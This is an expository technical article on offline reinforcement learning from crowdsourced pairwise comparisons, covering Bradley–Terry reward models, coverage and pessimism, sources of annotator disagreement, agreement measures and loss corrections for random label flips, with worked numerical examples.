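# Noisy crowd labels in batch reinforcement learning: how annotator disagreement affects the learned policy

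## Batch reinforcement learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that measures how well an action served some goal. Usually the program learns by trial and error, but in batch reinforcement learning it has to learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour alone. Many researchers say "offline" instead of "batch". Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prefer that name because "batch" also means the handful of examples that a program processes in one training step. The main reason to learn from recorded behaviour is that trials can be dangerous or expensive. For example, no hospital would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals do keep records of the treatments their doctors chose.

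Often the recordings contain no reward. One remedy is to pay people, typically on a crowdsourcing website, to say which of two recordings is better, and then to infer a reward from their answers. These answers are inconsistent, so the practical question is how much the inconsistency affects the behaviour the program learns, and which corrections help.

A simulated two-legged robot called Walker makes a convenient example, since Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, had crowd workers judge recordings of this kind. At each moment the robot is in some *state* (the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an *action* (a set of torques at those joints), which brings it to the next state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded walk, or in a short clip of it. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. The *reward*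 r(s, a) is the number attached to taking action a in state s, and the *return* of a trajectory adds up its rewards, with later ones usually counting for a little less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Theorists measure a learned policy by its *suboptimality*, which Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines as the best policy's expected return minus the learned policy's. With crowd labels, the program maximises a reward inferred from people's answers, but suboptimality depends on the true reward.

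### Why ask for comparisons

A batch algorithm needs a reward at every recorded step to distinguish good actions from bad ones, but many tasks don't supply one. *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) gives the example of the strategy game StarCraft, where the feedback is typically for the whole match and doesn't show which of the thousands of moves led to the result.

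One way around the problem is to have the program copy an expert instead of learning from rewards. The expert's behaviour must be close to optimal, and such an expert would be hard to find for Walker, since hardly anyone can steer an unfamiliar body by setting its torques. People can judge behaviour more easily than they can produce it. Zhang and Kashima point out that a sports fan can appreciate moves that only a professional could perform. Similarly, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two chatbot answers than to write an ideal one.

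A score out of five contains more information in principle than a comparison, because two scores can be turned into a comparison but not the reverse. However, people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements by experts, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed somewhat better with the group's consensus ranking when they made comparisons, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

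Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the error in the estimated quality of the items shrinks at the same rate for scores and comparisons as answers accumulate, up to constant factors. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy a single answer is. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that single scores were often significantly noisier than single comparisons across a variety of tasks. However, comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for conveying less information per answer.

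### From labels to a policy

Each answer becomes one record:

(trajectory 1, trajectory 2, label, annotator identity)

A comparison can be recorded as two clips, a label and the worker's identity number, for instance (walk 17, walk 42, "first is better", worker 208). Zhang and Kashima allow three labels, "first", "second" and "equally good", and assume that nothing is known about a worker beyond the identity number. Yuan and colleagues store only the two clips and the label. Without the worker's number, nobody can tell one careless worker who made ten errors from ten workers who made one each, and methods such as Zhang and Kashima's Deep Crowd-BT, which estimates how much to trust each label, have much less information to use.

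The standard pipeline then has three steps. First comes the reward model, usually a neural network, which takes a state and an action and outputs a number. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total, G. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, converts two totals into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

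Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who brought this method to modern neural networks, liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Write y = 1 if the worker chose the first clip, 0 for the second and ½ for a tie. Training adjusts the network to minimise the following quantity, summed over all records:

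loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

Minimising this loss is the same as making the collected labels as probable as possible.

Suppose the network currently gives the three steps of one Walker clip rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and those of a second clip 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The totals are 2.4 and 1.4, so the gap is 1 and P is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if a worker chooses the first clip and 1.31 if the worker chooses the second. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly each label changes the gap, is 0.27 for the first choice and 0.73 for the second. If the first clip is in fact better, a mistaken label therefore pushes the gap down almost three times as hard as a correct label pushes it up, so correct labels must outnumber mistaken ones to keep the gap from shrinking.

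Zhang and Kashima average the rewards in a clip instead of adding them, which in this example shrinks the gap to 0.33 and P to 0.58. When all clips have the same length, averaging only changes the scale. A more important limit, which Liu and colleagues stress, is that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If clips have equal length, adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves every probability the same. This shift doesn't change which policy is best if all walks last equally long, but it can when a fall ends the walk early, because each extra step upright then earns another 5. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero and removing early endings from their tasks.

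In the second step, the reward model adds a predicted reward to every state and action in the recordings, most of which no worker has judged. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual set-up as a small set of labelled pairs and a large set of unlabelled trajectories. Any errors the model learned from the labelled pairs therefore carry over to its predicted rewards for the unlabelled trajectories.

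The third step is to run an ordinary batch algorithm, which *Beyond Reward* (2023) calls "off-the-shelf". Many such algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, from the relation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

and then choose the action with the highest Q. Since each value includes the values that come after it, a wrong reward at one step also distorts the values of the steps that lead there. Nothing in this pipeline requires a simulator or a real robot. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, even drew the pairs for people to compare from the existing recordings, and learned some behaviours that the recordings did not explicitly show.

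### Coverage and pessimism

A policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by acting differently, and the data may contain little about how that would turn out. *Coverage* is the extent to which the recordings include the behaviour that a policy would produce. One measure divides how often the policy would visit a given state and action by how often that pair occurs in the data, and takes the largest such ratio over all pairs. If a new gait would spend 20% of its time in a deep crouch that makes up 1% of the recordings, the ratio is at least 20. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) derives guarantees in which the possible loss grows with the square root of this ratio and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps. A ratio of 20 therefore requires twenty times as much data as a ratio of 1 for the same guarantee.

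Poor coverage does particular damage because the algorithm looks for the maximum. Among many uncertain estimates the highest is often one that is too high by luck. Jiang and Xie explain the remedy with a choice among three options, which these invented figures for three gaits imitate:

| Gait | True average reward | Estimate from the data | Margin of error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
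| Leap | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

An algorithm that ranks the options by their estimated values picks the leap, which has only a few lucky recordings, and loses 0.60 compared with the long stride. *Pessimism* means ranking the options by their lower bounds instead, which selects the shuffle and loses 0.20. It also guarantees a loss of at most 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, because the shuffle's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least the long stride's lower bound of 0.45. The leap's huge margin of error does not affect this guarantee. In general, an algorithm without pessimism needs data that cover every policy it might consider, while a pessimistic one needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match.

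This kind of pessimism protects against having too few recordings, but much less against bad labels. In the standard pipeline, the batch algorithm treats predicted rewards as measurements. If the predicted reward for shuffling is too high, ten thousand recorded steps of shuffling produce a narrow margin of error around the wrong number.

### Learning without a second try

In the online version of this method, which Christiano and colleagues used, people compare clips of the policy's recent behavior, and the reward model trains on the new labels while the policy keeps learning. This tends to expose mistakes in the reward. If the model overrates leaning forward, Walker learns to lean until it topples, the workers see it fall, and their next answers lower the reward for leaning. In batch learning, nobody sees the new policy walk until training is over, so the error goes uncorrected.

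Running the policy during training helps even when the labels are perfect. Levine and colleagues cite a result about policies that imitate correct actions with a small error rate ε per step. Over H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε if the policy learns only from recordings, and as Hε if it can be run during training and receive correct actions for the states it reaches. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake, up to a constant factor. The bound is higher for learning from recordings because an early mistake takes the policy to states unlike any in the data, where it makes more mistakes.

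Christiano and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which the policy kept practising but all the labels came from the beginning of training. The policy performed poorly. On the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be given throughout learning. This is a warning for batch learning, but their policy could keep moving into situations that no label described and learn from the faulty rewards it collected there. A batch policy can't collect new data in response to such errors, and pessimism keeps it so close to the recorded behaviour that even a trivial reward gives a good policy on many standard benchmarks, as Shin (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

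### Why annotators disagree

Suppose ten workers compare the same two walks, and seven prefer the first. Fitted to these labels alone, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. It gives the same gap regardless of why the workers disagree, but whether that gap is sensible depends very much on the reason.

Some of the three may have pressed the wrong key by mistake. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered with the arrow keys and took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and anyone doing that several hundred times will occasionally slip. Slips happen even on easy pairs, but under the plain Bradley–Terry formula the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which keeps that chance at 5% or more. If slips explain the split, the true gap is larger than 0.85.

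When a comparison is hard, for example because two robots cover almost the same distance, even careful people will disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but differences between people cannot explain the result. The Bradley–Terry model describes this kind of disagreement well, and it is right to infer a small reward gap here.

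Workers who lack skill tend to repeat the same error. A worker who has never watched Walker may mistake the forward lunge before a fall for fast progress in every clip that contains one. Collecting more labels from the same unskilled workers won't cancel an error they share. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each video game for five minutes before judging it, since short clips make little sense to someone who doesn't know the rules.

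Other workers see clearly what happens but want different things. One prefers a faster walk, another a more upright one. The instructions for Walker tried to prevent this disagreement by putting movement to the right first and using height only to break ties. Such a rule works less well for a word like "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They distinguish people who interpret the question differently, which a better question can fix, from people whose values differ. Asking the same person twice reveals neither problem, because both groups answer consistently. A gap of 0.85 would then be a compromise between two rewards, and possibly one that nobody holds.

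Finally, a worker may misreport on purpose, for example by always choosing the walk in which the robot falls so that the trained robot will fall too. Yuan and colleagues list such attacks as a risk of large crowds. If three of the ten workers did this, then all seven honest workers agreed, and the gap should be far larger than 0.85. The saboteurs' labels are still useful if the identity numbers can be used to identify them, because someone who reliably gives the wrong answer to a two-way question reveals the right one.

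## Collecting comparisons from a crowd and measuring disagreement

Labels alone are not enough to distinguish a careless crowd from an unskilled or divided one. Before workers see any clips, a researcher has to arrange to collect most of the other information needed.

### Instructions and worked examples

The instructions determine what counts as a mistake. Christiano and colleagues put Walker's movement to the right first, while Yuan and colleagues ranked a steady gait above distance, so a robot that slips, walks on one leg or is about to fall loses to one that walks normally, even if the unsteady robot gets further. Suppose Walker covers four metres in one clip but is toppling at the end, and covers three metres steadily in another. A careful worker would pick the first clip under Christiano and colleagues' rule and the second under Yuan and colleagues'. Anyone who pooled the two projects'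 labels would mistake this disagreement for noise.

Even detailed rules leave gaps that workers have to fill themselves, and they won't all fill them in the same way. Yuan and colleagues told workers that Walker should use little energy, but a video doesn't show the torques at the joints, and none of the rules for choosing between two walks mentions energy. For cars on a straight road, the faster car wins if the difference exceeds 3 metres per second, and workers may answer "equal" if it is below 0.2. No rule covers two cars that both stay in the target lane and differ by 1 metre per second. For a robot hand that hammers in a nail, a deeper nail is better and a dropped hammer is worse, but the two criteria aren't ranked.

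Worked examples can close some of the gaps. Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people to label comparisons. The workers were aged 18 to 45, came from a wide range of professions and had no research experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. For each task, the researchers labelled five comparisons themselves and explained their reasoning in detail. For video games, they also asked the workers to play for at least ten minutes. They checked the labels during collection and improved the task description when they found common problems. This is sensible, but workers may answer slightly different questions before and after a revision, so it is worth recording which version of the instructions each worker saw.

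Another option is to split the question into narrower ones. For one Walker data set, Yuan and colleagues asked workers to compare each pair on five attributes: speed, stride, preference for one leg, torso height and similarity to a human walk. If workers also give an overall verdict, their answers on the attributes help explain it. When two people agree on which robot is faster and which is more upright but prefer different robots, they probably want different things from the robot rather than seeing its movement differently.

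### Ties, skips and records

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, and Yuan and colleagues both let annotators answer "equal", which they store as a label of ½. In the loss from the previous section, this label pulls the two clips' totals together. If the model's current gap is 1, so that it gives the higher-scoring clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred, a tie pushes the gap down with a slope of 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use a version of the loss in which ties have no effect. This discards information, because a worker's judgment that two clips are equally good is evidence that the gap is small.

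Workers who aren't given a tie option have to guess on close pairs, and their guesses look like disagreement. When ties are allowed, some workers choose them constantly and others never do. A numerical threshold makes the use of ties more uniform. Yang and colleagues apply one to scripted labels, which a program computes from the benchmark's own reward. Two clips tie if their returns differ by less than 5% of the average reward per step times the number of steps. For 200-step clips with an average reward of 0.4 per step, the margin is 4 points. Yang and colleagues dropped the rule for a maze task because rewards there are so rare that nearly every pair would have tied.

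A skip, unlike a tie, means that the worker cannot judge, perhaps because the video failed to load or the clip shows too little. When comparing finished policies, Kim and colleagues allowed skips for pairs in which both robots had failed equally. Storing a skip as ½ would pull the gap towards zero without evidence, so skips and ties need separate codes.

Each record should include the annotator's ID, which clip was on the left, and how long the answer took. The last two take almost no space to store, and nobody can reconstruct them later. The position of the clips matters because some people favour one side when they are unsure or bored. Swapping the sides at random can cancel the effect of this habit on average.

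### Trusted test items

Trusted test items are comparisons that experts have already labelled. Researchers mix them in with ordinary comparisons and reject the work of any annotator who gets too many of them wrong. Yuan and colleagues filtered their crowd this way, using a small set of test items and an accuracy threshold.

How well such a filter works depends heavily on the number of test items. Suppose a worker has to get 80% of them right. The chance of passing is then:

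| Worker's true accuracy | 4 or more right out of 5 | 16 or more right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 96% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% |
| 50% (guessing) | 19% | 0.6% |

With five screening items, almost one guesser in five passes. With twenty, nearly all guessers fail, but about a quarter of the mediocre workers still pass.

Yuan and colleagues tested their procedure on a simulated car turning left at a junction. Experts first labelled a sample of 300 clips. Five crowd participants each annotated 100 clips under three conditions: with the task description alone, with the five worked examples added, and with the filter added as well. Accuracy rose with each addition, and in the last condition the labels matched the experts' 98% of the time.

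This is a good result, but the task is easy because the rules for the left turn form a short checklist. A car that reaches the finish line beats one that doesn't, and a car that collides or leaves the road loses. Otherwise the faster car wins, unless the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. The test shows that untrained people can apply such a checklist much as experts do. It is weak evidence that they would also match experts on Walker, where a worker must decide what "walking abnormally" looks like, and even weaker evidence for judging similarity to a human walk, which has no checklist.

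Part of the improvement may also come from selection alone. If half the workers in a crowd are right 90% of the time and half 70%, the average is 80%. After the twenty-item filter in the table, the average among those who remain is 86%, although no worker has improved. This does no harm on the left-turn task. But on a task where people legitimately want different things, the same filter would remove workers who disagreed with the experts, however careful they were, and the high agreement among those who remained would hide that the crowd had been divided.

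Some settings allow no test items at all. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own questions. The company cannot prepare correct answers to questions it hasn't seen, and it cannot make users answer the same question twice. Cai and Li propose to generate the two answers with two different models, one better than the other, so that attentive users should favour the better model. If a fully attentive user would choose the better model's answer with probability μ, and a user's attentiveness η runs from 0 (tossing a coin) to 1, then

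P(user chooses the better model's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

A user who chooses the better model 60% of the time might be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or only 20% attentive when μ is 1. Because the labels are equally consistent with both, Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts estimate μ separately from a few tens of comparisons, so the method again depends on trusted labels. That number of comparisons also seems too small when the models are close in quality. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 0.6, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so the experts could easily conclude that the two models are equally good.

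### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Trusted items measure how closely workers agree with experts. Agreement among workers can be measured without experts if several people label the same comparisons, which is called *overlap*. The raw agreement of two annotators is the share of their common comparisons on which they gave the same answer. For a single comparison with many labels, it is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. If seven of ten workers prefer the first walk, 21 pairs agree on the first and 3 on the second, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%.

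Some of this agreement is luck. Two workers who each press "first" 90% of the time without looking will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from psychology, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. We calculate C by multiplying the two annotators' frequencies for each answer and adding up the products. For the two button-pressers, A and C are both 0.82, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and a negative κ means the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

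With two possible answers and randomly swapped sides, the chance agreement C is close to 0.5, so a raw agreement of 58% gives κ = 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16. If the form also offers a tie option, and each annotator answers "equal" 20% of the time and splits the rest evenly, C falls to 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, and the same 58% gives κ = 0.34. Kappas from forms with and without a tie option are therefore not comparable.

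### Two crowds with the same agreement

Take 100 workers who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Suppose a second crowd of 100 workers never makes a mistake, but 70 of them always prefer the faster walk and 30 always prefer the more upright one. In every comparison the faster robot is the less upright, so 70% of the labels favour one clip and 30% the other, as they do on average in the first crowd. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of workers, 2,850 share a preference and always agree, while the other 2,100 always disagree. The average agreement is 2,850 / 4,950, which is again 58%.

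Averages can't separate these crowds, but particular pairs can:

| | Careless crowd | Divided crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers from the same camp | no camps | 100% |
| Two workers from different camps | no camps | 0% |
| Any two workers, on average | 58% | 58% |
| Typical pair | close to 58% | either 100% or 0% |

A majority vote among many workers recovers the right answer in the careless crowd, but in the divided crowd it recovers only what the larger camp wants. Collecting more labels doesn't help the other thirty people.

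Real groups of workers overlap much more than this in their preferences. Suppose two groups prefer the same clip in 70% of comparisons, and each worker picks the wrong clip by mistake 10% of the time. Two workers from the same group then agree on 82% of comparisons, and two from different groups on about 63%. If a pair has 20 comparisons in common, the margin of error on their agreement is around 20 points, about as large as the difference between those two rates. With 100 in common, it is 8 to 10 points, and the groups can start to be told apart.

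Few collections have that much overlap. If 100 workers share out 2,000 comparisons and each comparison gets one label, no two workers label the same comparison, so nobody can calculate their agreement. Giving every worker the same 50 extra comparisons would require 5,000 more labels, and the section on combining labels discusses whether repeated labels are worth paying for. Trusted test items provide some overlap without extra labels, since every worker answers the same ones, as long as the researcher keeps the answers of workers who failed. But experts tend to choose test items with a clear answer, where camps are least likely to disagree.

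Agreement between workers is an unreliable measure of their accuracy. If all workers are right with the same probability p and err independently, κ equals (2p − 1)², so a κ of 0.16 corresponds to p = 0.7. But errors cluster on hard comparisons, which can make this estimate too high. Suppose everyone is right on the easy half of the comparisons and guesses on the other half. True accuracy and raw agreement are then both 75%, which gives κ = 0.5 and an estimated accuracy of 85%. A worse problem is that people who share a mistaken idea agree as often as people who share a correct one. A κ of 0.16 therefore also fits workers who are right only 30% of the time, and ruling that out requires an outside reference.

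### Measured error rates

Published error rates use different references, and they vary enormously:

| Labels | Reference | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, left turn, with examples and filter (Yuan and colleagues) | Experts' labels | 2% |
| People, pen-human (Yang and colleagues) | Benchmark reward | 60% |
| People, pen-cloned (Yang and colleagues) | Benchmark reward | 55% |

For comparison, Zhou and Biyik (2026) generated artificial labels for the main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, setting the noise so that roughly 5 to 15% were mistaken.

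In the two pen tasks from the Adroit benchmark collection, a simulated hand turns a pen towards a target angle. The pen-human recordings come from human demonstrations, and the pen-cloned recordings come from a policy trained to imitate behaviour. Yang and colleagues measured how often people's labels contradicted the benchmark's reward, and describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

These are not crowd labels. Yuan and colleagues had crowd workers label 2,000 comparisons for each of the same two tasks, but Yang and colleagues used a set of 100 comparisons from Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues labelled the tasks in their paper themselves, because they considered crowd labels noisy and thought that control tasks need experts. They probably labelled the pen tasks too, but their paper doesn't describe those. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how often crowd workers err.

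With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points. The 55% is consistent with coin tossing, and the 60% is borderline, since 100 fair tosses give 60 or more heads about 3% of the time. The figures do show that the labels were far from the 5 to 15% that Zhou and Biyik assumed.

If the true rate is above one half, carelessness alone can't explain it. Someone who presses one of two buttons at random contradicts the reward half the time, and any mixture of guessing and correct answers gives a rate below that. To exceed one half, the labels must go against the reward more often than with it. One possible reason is that the annotators followed a different criterion. If this criterion contradicts the reward in a share c of comparisons, and the annotators also slip with probability e, the observed rate is

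c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

With an observed conflict rate of 60% and a slip rate of 10%, the underlying conflict rate c is 62.5%. It is higher than the observed rate because slips pull the observed rate towards one half.

Such a conflict could easily arise in the pen task. Yuan and colleagues' instructions for this task favour the clip in which the pen *eventually* reaches the target angle, whereas a clip's return is the sum of the rewards at all its steps. A clip in which the hand holds the pen at the right angle for 80 steps and then drops it can therefore earn a higher return than one in which the hand gets the pen into place only for the last 10 of 100 steps. A person who judges by how the clip ends would choose the second. Kim and colleagues' annotators may not have used this rule, but any rule based on the outcome would produce some contradictions of this kind.

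Another possible explanation is that somebody swapped "first" and "second" when saving or loading the file. Ties may also inflate the figure, because Kim and colleagues allowed a neutral answer. If each neutral answer counts as a contradiction whenever the reward favours one clip, a person who picks among the three answers at random would contradict the reward 67% of the time. The right fix depends on the cause. Reversing every label would completely repair a swapped file, but if the annotators had a different criterion, it would train the hand to do what they disliked. A second expert could help identify the cause by labelling the same 100 comparisons. If the two experts agreed on 85% of them, the labels would be too consistent to call noisy.

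In Kim and colleagues' other tasks, a different criterion is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement. They compared their own labels with scripted ones and found high disagreement in every task. In one pair of clips, the scripted label ranks a four-legged robot lying flipped over in a maze above an upright one that is further from the goal. In another, the scripted label doesn't take into account that Walker is falling. Such contradictions are inevitable because the instructions tell annotators to rank an unsteady robot lower even if it has travelled further. Kim and colleagues' labels are errors by the benchmark's reward, but they describe a good walk better than the reward does.

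Experts can also rush. Kim and colleagues report that most of their label sets took people at most ten minutes to label, including some with 500 comparisons. That is at most 1.2 seconds per comparison for those sets, although each clip lasts three seconds. Either the reported time is too low or the experts often decided without watching both clips to the end.

For crowd labels on tasks like Walker, the evidence of disagreement is only indirect. Zhou and Biyik fitted reward models to Yuan and colleagues' labels with five different methods, and none of the models predicted held-out labels well. They suspect that the crowd held several distinct preferences, which their methods, designed for a single annotator, could not represent. Carelessness would have a similar effect. If each label is correct with probability 0.9, even a perfect model's average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability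 it gave to the label that occurred) can't exceed −0.33. With a probability of 0.7, the limit is −0.61, close to the −0.69 expected from guessing. The models may also have predicted poorly because they scored each state separately, while Kim and colleagues argue that people's judgments depend on earlier events and on a few striking moments. Pairwise agreement between workers could help to decide among these explanations, but it can't be computed because Yuan and colleagues' records don't identify the annotators.

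## Random label errors and how to correct the training loss

Like Yuan and colleagues' records, most public preference datasets omit annotators' identities, so methods that estimate each annotator's reliability can't be used. The simplest remaining assumption is that every label has the same probability e, called the flip rate, of being reversed, regardless of who gave it or how hard the comparison was.

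### What flipped labels do to the reward

Let d be the true reward of the first clip minus that of the second. Without flips, the Bradley–Terry probability of a "first" label is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). With flips, a "first" label comes either from an intended "first" that survived or from an intended "second" that flipped:

P("first") = (1 − e)σ(d) + e(1 − σ(d)) = e + (1 − 2e)σ(d)

As long as e is below one half, this probability still rises with d and crosses one half at d = 0. With enough labels, the majority therefore favours the better clip in every comparison, which preserves the order of the clips.

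The sizes of the differences don't. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit assumes that e is zero, so it settles on the difference that would produce the observed share of "first" labels without any flips. Suppose e is 0.3 and every clip is compared with the same baseline clip, whose reward is 0:

| True reward | Share of labels favouring the clip | Fitted reward | Fitted as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
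| 0.1 | 51.0% | 0.040 | 40% |
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.374 | 37% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 0.629 | 31% |
| 5 | 69.7% | 0.835 | 17% |

Label errors shrink small reward differences to 1 − 2e times their true size, here 0.4, and shrink large ones proportionally more. No fitted difference can exceed log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, because 30% of the labels are wrong even for the easiest comparison.

Uneven shrinkage matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Walker can take a safe step worth 1, or a risky step that has a 58% chance of being worth 2 and is otherwise worth 0. The risky step is better, with an expected reward of 1.16. Under the fitted rewards, however, its expected reward is 0.58 × 0.629 = 0.365, less than the safe step's 0.374, so the policy wrongly chooses the safe step. It makes the same mistake for any chance of success between 50% and 59%. If all rewards had shrunk by the same factor, it would have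 chosen correctly. Batch algorithms routinely make such choices, because Q averages over the states that an action might lead to.

Flips also make each label less informative. A label's Fisher information about d is the squared slope of the label's probability, divided by the label's variance. Near a tie, flips reduce the slope from 1/4 to (1 − 2e)/4 and leave the variance at 1/4, so the information falls by the factor (1 − 2e)². At e = 0.3, a label carries 16% as much information as a clean one, so the same precision requires 6.25 times as many labels. For a true difference of 2, it requires about 13.5 times as many, because flips add variance to labels that would otherwise be fairly predictable. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) shows the same dependence for language models when good and bad answers are hard to separate, with the number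 of comparisons needed growing at least as 1/(1 − 2e)².

The share of labels that contradict the true order is easily confused with e, but it can be large even when e is zero. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human annotators and drew 300,000 labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of these, 33.6% contradicted the large model's ranking, although e was zero. Such contradictions are most common near ties, and the ordinary loss already allows for them. The researchers trained small reward models on these labels and used the models to select answers. The best achievable true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it did with noiseless labels. Setting e to 0.336 would have made the loss correct for random errors that these labels did not contain.

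### Two corrections for a known flip rate

The first correction puts e into the likelihood. If P is the reward model's probability, before any flip, of the choice that was recorded, the loss becomes

loss = −log[(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)]

With enough data, the model can match the observed shares only if it estimates d correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which is equivalent to this correction with e = 0.05, because half of random answers are correct by chance.

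The second correction changes the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply it to language models:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss(label) − e · loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) traces the corrected loss to Natarajan and colleagues' "method of unbiased estimators" from 2013. At a flip rate of e = 0.3, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the ordinary loss for the recorded label minus 0.75 times the ordinary loss for the opposite label. For a pair with a fitted gap of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for one label and 1.31 for the other. If the first label is correct, the corrected loss is −0.44 when that label is recorded and 2.06 when it is flipped. The average is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the loss a clean label would have given.

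The two corrections treat individual labels very differently. The table shows how hard one label pushes the gap in its own direction at e = 0.3. It includes a third, "conservative" loss, which adds the two terms with weights 0.7 and 0.3 instead of subtracting one from the other:

| Loss | Label fits the model, gap 1 | Label contradicts it, gap 1 | Label contradicts it, gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
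| e in the likelihood | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Unbiased | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Conservative | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Under the likelihood correction, a label that contradicts a confident model has almost no effect on training, because the correction treats the label as probably flipped. This protects a good model, but a confidently wrong model barely changes in response to the labels that could correct it. The unbiased loss gives contradicting labels the most weight, so correct labels have to outweigh the flipped ones.

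The reward that minimises the likelihood correction is the right one if e is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the correction is biased because its average differs from the clean loss, but that bias affects only the value of the loss. The conservative loss does bias the learned rewards. It shrinks them a second time, so a true difference of 1 ends up at 0.15 instead of 0.374. At best, it keeps a model from becoming overconfident.

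Making the loss unbiased increases its variance. When the losses under the two possible labels differ by 1, flips at rate e add a variance of e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.3 at e = 0.3, 6 at e = 0.4 and about 25 at e = 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, under good coverage and for a simple class of policies, the bound on suboptimality grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), which is 2.5 at e = 0.3. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, restoring it takes 6.25 times as many.

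*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is. With one label per comparison, the corrected loss has no lower limit, because a flexible network can memorise every label and push the loss towards minus infinity by widening the gaps. The cancellation works only if the network has to give similar comparisons similar answers, so that correct and flipped labels affect the same predictions.

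### Guessing the flip rate

In practice nobody knows e. If g is the guess and q the observed share of "first" labels, both corrections lead in the long run to the difference whose σ equals (q − g)/(1 − 2g). With a true flip rate of 0.3, the example becomes:

| Guess | Fitted value of reward 1 | Fitted value of reward 2 | Chance of success needed to prefer the risky step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 59% |
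| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
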